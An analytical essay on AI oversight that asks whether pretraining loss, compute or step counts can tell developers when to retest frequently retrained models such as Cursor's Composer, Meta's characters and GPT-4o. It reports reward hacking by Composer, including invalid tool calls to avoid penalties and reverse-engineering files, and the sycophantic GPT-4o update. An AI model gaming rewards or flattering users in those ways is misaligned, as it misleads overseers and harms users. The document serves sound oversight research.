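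Comparisons between one company's models can also mislead if the company changes its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 225 on a passage, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 225. Their losses per token are then 0.90 and 1.00, even though they predict the passage equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises this concern about OpenAI's chart, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Comparisons between GPT-4o and later models are unaffected if those models kept the newer tokenizer.

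### Equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports the figures below in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Loss, on its developer's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
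| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in about eight months with no measurable change in loss. Most of that gain came between versions 3.6 and 3.7. The total gain is slightly larger than the 9.5-point gap between two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, whose losses do differ (0.250 and 0.237).

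The contrast is larger at OpenAI. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002, about a month's progress at the pace before 2026, while the score rose 22 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the comparison, loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose 27.4 points. GPT-4.5 had a better base than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a given loss tends to guarantee a minimum level of capability but doesn't set a maximum.

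Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning (RL). Part of the gain also depends on compute used after training, because o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer. RL taught them to use that extra text productively, but each answer takes more compute. A training counter would include the RL but not the compute used for longer answers.

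Two base models can also have the same loss but different strengths. For example, one might predict chemistry better and the other history. OpenAI's test text is code, so it would reveal little about a difference in biology. For the capability scores, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models as the public can use them, so comparisons within each company are safer than comparisons between them.

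If OpenAI's chart is right, the gap between base and product extended beyond a few releases. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. This longer comparison is less certain because the change of tokenizer could hide some improvement in the base.

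### The argument over a shared limit

Pachocki's case for perplexity starts from the view that most of the techniques AI developers use harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Progress in prediction should therefore precede progress elsewhere. OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

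Loss is also a practical measure because it is a single number that covers a broad range of text and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. A developer can measure it before RL begins, when it may give warning of abilities that no test has yet revealed. Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no developer cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone.

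Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The equal-loss families are the main evidence against using loss as a limit, but Kaplan also argues that developers could make their losses look worse while giving up almost nothing. They might change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add another training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. These changes don't have to weaken the model after RL, and no customer pays for a low pretraining loss. A developer could make a capability score look worse only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

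A limit on pretraining might also encourage developers to take smaller base models and train them much harder with RL. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, since Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and intense training can magnify the effect of a single badly designed reward. In automated tests of four models that went through post-training together, those with stronger bases misbehaved less. Their scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its behaviour.

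OpenAI worries that a stronger base can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

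The incentive problem is milder for a training counter that starts after release. A developer could avoid the counter by moving training into the pretraining of a new base model, but developers' own policies already call for testing new frontier models.

### Loss and total compute as signals for retesting

Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing when to stop or slow development, not when to retest a deployed model. Pretraining loss is poorly suited to the second decision because a developer measures it once, on the base model, and the measurement stays the same however much RL follows. A trigger based on it would never prompt a retest of a model that keeps training. Measuring the updated model's loss instead would help little, because OpenAI reports that reasoning before an answer does not reduce perplexity.

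The Sonnet figures also show a weakness in Anthropic's first policy, which suggested estimating effective compute from loss. By that measure, the three models would have shown no growth, and only the policy's time limit for fine-tuning would have required new tests.

Across generations with new pretraining, loss follows capability much more closely. These are Anthropic's recent models, including three it has not released:

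| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Models with a lower loss scored higher, except for the August internal model. It had a better base than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. It also scored 3.6 points below Fable 5.2, whose loss was almost the same. Less post-training could explain both gaps, but so could a difference in method.

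Even without that model, the score gained for a given drop in loss varies. The score rose 2.4 points for each 0.001 drop in loss between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but 0.3 points between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Rounding makes the first figure quite uncertain, because the loss changed by only 0.002, but it cannot account for the whole difference. OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that improvement in capability scores did not speed up nearly as much as the fall in loss did in 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set behind those losses is small.

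Kaplan thinks total compute is an even worse guide to capability. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one training run. Models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵.

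This is strong evidence against comparing models from different years by their FLOP totals, but weaker evidence against using a FLOP counter for one model whose developer keeps the same methods between assessments. Algorithms improve a great deal over two years but may hardly change in the three weeks between two updates.

### What post-training compute bought

The equal-loss families show that a measure taken at the end of pretraining misses later growth, but not that a count of post-training compute would have tracked it. The growth could have come from more RL, but also from better data, better reward design, solutions from a stronger model, or longer answers. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know how much compute went into post-training each model, and companies rarely publish that.

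OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, according to a figure cited by Khatri and colleagues. If we count o1's RL compute as one unit and assume the whole gain over GPT-4o came from RL, the first unit added 15.5 points. The next nine or more units added 6.5 points in total, or at most 0.7 points each, which is less than a twentieth of what the first unit added.

If a developer had a safety buffer of 5 points on this index, it would need to retest after about a third of a unit at the early rate, but only after almost seven units at the late rate. A developer that calibrated its threshold on the step from o1 to o3, then applied it to a fresh base model, could let the model gain more than 15 points before the first test.

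Two increments are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and these fit the S-shaped law from the earlier RL experiments and a logarithmic law about equally well. The o3 run may also have used better methods, in which case compute alone would have added less than 6.5 points. A point on the index also may not represent the same amount of ability at 130 as at 145.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows the effect of a single run more clearly, because DeepSeek trained it with RL directly on the base model DeepSeek v3. Khatri and colleagues estimate that its 10,400 steps of 512 attempts used 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining. By that estimate, the compute used to pretrain the base model would be enough for about 27 such runs.

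Counting tokens gives a lower figure. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a close relative of R1-Zero, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics competition. If R1-Zero's attempts had averaged that length, the run would have processed 64 billion tokens. With 37 billion weights active for each token, the 8ND formula gives 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6 percent of pretraining compute. Part of the sixfold gap could arise if the higher figure is a share of chip time, because chips usually reach a lower share of their peak speed in RL than in pretraining. The earlier estimate of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for this run may therefore be several times too high.

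A step also takes more compute as a model learns to reason at length. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, one of these steps processes about half a million tokens. The version of R1 released in May 2025 averages 23,000 tokens per attempt on AIME problems, and at that length a step processes almost 12 million. In both cases, 512 attempts marked right or wrong supply at most 512 bits of information. Two blocks of 1,000 steps could therefore differ 23-fold in compute even if the model learned from the same number of scores in each.

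*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* extends this comparison to harder tasks. Late in pretraining, a model can gain about 3 bits per token. RL supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token when attempts are 10,000 tokens long, and less than 0.000001 when they are a million tokens long. As developers move to longer tasks, a model will therefore have received fewer and fewer scores by the time it reaches a fixed FLOP threshold. According to the essay, these ratios should not be given too much weight, because they are only upper limits and some bits are worth far more than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of the text in pretraining has little value.

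The same essay suggests that RL produces deep gains in the subjects a developer trains on and fewer gains elsewhere. If so, we can't tell from the 10.5-point gap between the Sonnet models whether their abilities in biology or hacking, which a reassessment would test, changed by more or less than the average.

More data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute. A company-wide breakdown would not give the compute used for any one model, but Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Those evaluators could save several checkpoints from one post-training run, test each for dangerous capabilities, and compare the results with the steps, tokens and FLOP used up to that point. Repeating this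 on the same base model with a different training recipe would show how well a threshold set for one kind of training works for another.

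## Systems that are retrained while in use

Some companies already train their products on how people react to them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has released new versions of one model about every two hours and another about every five hours. Meta and OpenAI have updated widely used chat models every month or every few months. What the companies have published is mostly about user satisfaction, so it contains more evidence about behaviour than about capability.

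### Cursor's live training

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. In September 2025, when Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains it. The model learns by RL from users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

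0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns most by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance.

The RL used to train Cursor's Tab model needs users' reactions to the current version's own suggestions. After each update, releasing the new version and collecting fresh data takes Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected. That is a large change in behaviour but little evidence of greater coding ability.

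Cursor's Composer model takes on larger jobs, reading and editing files and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described its live training in March 2026, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It updates all the model's weights.
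3. It runs the new version through automated tests, including CursorBench, a set of coding tasks from its own engineers' work.
4. If the tests reveal no significant regressions, it releases the new version.

Because Cursor tests for regressions, a version that had become much better at breaking into computer networks could pass. But the company tests several versions a day, so frequent automated testing is practical.

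In a comparison on live users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent and response time by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many cycles produced these gains, so readers can't calculate the gain per update.

Cursor's larger capability gains came from training before release. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. It trained the model further on code, then used RL in simulated coding sessions. The score on CursorBench rose from 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 percent for Composer 2. Performance over several attempts improved along with average performance, whereas in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, RL raised average performance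 but lowered performance over several attempts.

Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains why live training plays a smaller part in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. People have to find a model useful before they will give it feedback, so Cursor cannot build one from scratch this way. Live training also gets only one attempt at each request, while simulated training can compare many attempts at the same task. Cassano hopes live training will become more important.

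### Reward hacking in use

Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing better work, which is called *reward hacking*. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits had fallen.

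Both tricks could make a model look less capable than it is, so a lower score after an update doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability.

In simulated training, Cursor deleted features from programs and asked Composer 2.5 to restore them. The model's reward hacking on these tasks revealed reverse-engineering skills. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once worked out the format of a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function's signature, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Hackers use similar skills, so monitoring for reward hacking could also give a developer a reason to retest the model for dangerous capabilities.

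SpaceXAI has since acquired Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A developer of large general-purpose models can therefore now draw on Cursor's experience with live training.

### Meta's fifteen versions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a slower retraining process for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced 15 versions of a chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. It trained each version from the same checkpoint, Llama 3.1 70B, on data that included recent conversations with earlier versions. Before releasing a version, it ran automated safety tests and had people try to provoke harmful answers.

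Nie and colleagues also published general benchmark scores from before the launch, most of which stayed stable or improved from version 2 to version 7. Meanwhile, the share of responses that broke the instructions for a character fell from 26.6 to 7.5 percent. Several rounds of training had thus changed the model's behaviour much more than its general abilities. Version 7 scored below the standard Llama model on all eight benchmarks used to compare them, including 50.5 against 68.0 percent on a mathematics test. The benchmarks cover knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and code, but not dangerous capabilities.

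After the launch, seven of eight new versions increased how often or how much people used the characters. Version 12 was the exception, and usage fell by 2.9 percent among people who used the characters. Meta had trained that version to score well on a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time on conversations from ordinary users, but only 43.7 percent of the time on internal conversations. Meta now treats a rate above 65 percent, or a large gap between the two rates, as a warning of overfitting. That warning depends on how an update changed the model's answers, which a count of training steps cannot measure.

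When users of Cognition's bug-checking model reported false alarms that it could have avoided by looking up a variable's definition, the company built tools for that lookup, added them to the product and the training setup, and retrained the model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes learning from users' follow-up messages by comparing the model's answer with the one it would have given had it already seen the follow-up. Tested on real conversations, the method improved instruction-following without weakening other abilities.

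### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training, because real users notice when a model fails them. A flawed OpenAI update in April 2025 is a counterexample, because the users who tried it liked it.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

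The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI also tested the combined update before release. Results were generally good in automated tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although it had research under way on related problems.

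By 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. The next day, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems such as deception, hallucination and poor personality could now block a launch. It promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes.

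This is evidence about behaviour, and OpenAI did not report any new dangerous capability. It also did not publish the number of steps or amount of compute used in the update. A training counter would probably not have helped, because it would only have prompted a retest, and OpenAI did retest the model but had no test that caught the problem.

A dangerous capability could also go unnoticed for longer than sycophancy did. The flattery appeared in millions of ordinary conversations, and users noticed it within days. Few users would discover that an update had made a model better at designing a pathogen, and those seeking such help would have no reason to report it.

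### Thresholds for a model updated every day

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter example model updates all its weights every day, using 20 million tokens. By the 6ND formula, each update takes 8.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model's pretraining took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so compute triggers and a six-month rule would lead to these intervals:

| Trigger | First reassessment | Tokens by then |
|---|---|---|
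| One third of pretraining compute | After about 680 years | 5 trillion |
| 1% of pretraining compute | After about 20 years | 150 billion |
| 0.01% of pretraining compute | After 75 days | 1.5 billion |
| One millionth of pretraining compute | Every day | 20 million |
| Six months | After about 182 days | 3.6 billion |

The highest threshold is the EU's, which only decides when another company becomes responsible for a model it has modified.

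For a step count, the interval depends on the batch size. If each training example has 2,000 tokens, the developer trains on 10,000 examples a day:

| Examples per batch | Steps per day | 500-step threshold | 10,000-step threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,250 | Same day | 8 days |
| 100 | 100 | 5 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 days | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.4 years | 27 years |

Cursor's training covers a similar range. In simulated training, a step takes 5 to 15 minutes, or 96 to 288 steps a day. In live training, the company takes very large steps because users' reactions are a noisy signal. If it takes one step per five-hour cycle, it makes about five a day, and a step counter would run 20 to 60 times faster during simulated training.

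The compute intervals depend on how much live data a product supplies. A model with 32 billion active weights, as many as Composer 2, would use about 9.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day if it trained on a billion tokens every five hours. That is 110 times as much as the example model, so it would reach 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount in the table's 1 percent row, in 68 days instead of 20 years. (Cursor collects billions of tokens per cycle but does not say how many it trains on.) A compute counter would adjust to this difference, while a calendar rule would allow six months in both cases.

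A threshold that gives a convenient interval between assessments is easy to choose. Anthropic's older policy allowed about a month for a full assessment. The example model would use 0.004 percent of its pretraining compute in a month and about 0.024 percent in six months, so any threshold between those figures would be practical for the evaluators.

A single day's update uses 1.3 millionths of pretraining compute, the same share as the s1 run that raised a model's mathematics score by 23 points. The 0.01 percent threshold would allow 75 updates of that size before requiring a test, while a threshold low enough to catch each one would require a full assessment every day. Most daily updates presumably have much smaller effects, but a compute count doesn't show which ones. If the developer uses the same amount of data each day, a compute threshold triggers assessments at fixed intervals.

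If a large jump occurs on a random day, the model will stay in use for half the interval, on average, before the next assessment. That is over five weeks with the 0.01 percent threshold, three months with the six-month rule and ten years with the 1 percent threshold.

Lighter tests on every version, like Cursor's, could shorten this delay if they cover dangerous skills and flag gains as well as losses. With 1,000 independent questions and a score near 50 percent, sampling error in the difference between two versions is about 2.2 percentage points. A developer that compared each version only with the previous day's would notice a jump of 10 points immediately but could miss a gain of 0.1 points a day. Comparing the current version with the one evaluators last assessed in full would make the slow gain just as clear after 100 days, when it would also total 10 points.

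### Keeping the count

Developers often maintain many versions of one model. Suppose the example model's developer trains a separate adapter for each of 1,000 customers, using 10 million tokens per adapter. Each adapter takes 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so together they take 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.044 percent of pretraining compute. A company-wide counter with a threshold of 0.01 percent would trigger a reassessment at the 225th adapter, even though no customer's version had received more than one small training run. It would make more sense to count separately how much training each version in use has received since the last assessed weights. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, so it may soon face this choice.

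Counting each version separately also has a weakness, because it can leave out training that contributed to the released version. A developer could train 1,000 adapters, test them all and release only the best. The released version's total would cover one training run, even though its abilities would also reflect its selection from 1,000 candidates. Similarly, OpenAI's updates often combine many adjustments that it has tested separately. The combined model's total should include the training for every adjustment in it.

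To handle rollbacks, a developer needs to save a running total of training with each version. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, that version's total would have returned to its earlier value, whereas a single total for the whole product would still have included the withdrawn training. However, if a developer trains the restored model on conversations with the withdrawn one, that training may bring back some of the change, and the restored version's total will grow only by the training on those conversations.

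Training compute is harder to count when a developer rebuilds a model from an older checkpoint. Suppose evaluators assess version A, which the developer trained from a base model using 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP. The developer then returns to the base model and trains version B using 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Subtracting the totals gives 0.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which understates how different the versions could be, because version B shares none of version A's training after the base model. Counting all of version B's training since the base model gives 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

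Meta rebuilt each of its versions in this way. Cursor also built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, and OpenAI describes its post-training as starting from a pretrained base. A late version's total may be no higher than an early one's, even though its training data draws on what the developer learned from all the versions between them. Under Google's policy of checking for material changes after each post-training run, the developer would compare the rebuilt model, however it was made, with the last one assessed.

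By the time evaluators finish an assessment, a month of daily updates may have added another 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the counter should restart at that figure instead of zero. The threshold should also be lower if less of the buffer remains. A quick automated check should not reset the counter, because it doesn't rule out what a full assessment would.

### Staying under a limit

A developer could exploit some of these choices to avoid an assessment. If a rule applies to each modification separately, the developer can divide a long run into nightly updates, which the wording of the EU's guidelines might permit. Applying the limit to a cumulative total prevents this. If the limit is on steps, the developer can use larger batches. In the step table, increasing the batch size from 100 to 10,000 examples lengthens the interval between assessments from 100 days to 27 years with no reduction in data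 or compute. Larger batches don't help the developer avoid a limit on FLOP, but training adapters can still reduce the counted FLOP by a third.

Two versions of a model can also each stay under the limit while their combined training exceeds it. If a developer trains each version to 60 percent of the threshold and then merges them, the merged model's count should start at 120 percent. Otherwise, the developer could repeatedly train versions in parallel and merge them without any version reaching the limit.

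The developer can also shift improvements to methods that aren't counted. It can build better tools, as Cognition did, change the system prompt, as OpenAI did to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy before the rollback, or distil a skill from a separate model. A developer that schedules an assessment just before its most effective training run will start that run with the count at zero.

Most of these practices have ordinary uses. Cursor needs large batches because its live data is noisy, and adapters are cheaper to store and serve than full copies of a model. An auditor would therefore struggle to infer bad faith from a low count. To check the count, the auditor would need a record of each version's starting checkpoint, the training since then, any merges, and the last full assessment the version relies on.

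### Missing measurements

In their accounts of these systems, Cursor, Meta and OpenAI do not compare dangerous-capability scores with cumulative steps, tokens or FLOP. Meta's benchmark scores for successive versions come closest, but they cover general skills and mostly predate the public launch. Cursor charted Composer's training score across successive live versions, but that score measures how well the model did what Cursor rewarded. The main text of the Composer 2 report gives coding scores for three releases but no results from dangerous-capability tests.

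Without such measurements, people outside these companies cannot estimate r, the capability gained per unit on the counter, for a live product. They also cannot tell how often an ordinary update has an unusually large effect, and an average over a few weeks would reveal little about rare jumps.

A company could collect this evidence from versions it has already released. At one version every five hours, Cursor would produce about 880 in six months. In simulated training, Cursor sends each update to its servers as a compressed list of changes of a few gigabytes. If live updates compress equally well, it could store all 880 in a few terabytes. Evaluators could test one version a week on a fixed set of biology and hacking tasks, then test the versions in between wherever a score had jumped. They would also need to test one unchanged version repeatedly to learn how much scores vary by chance.
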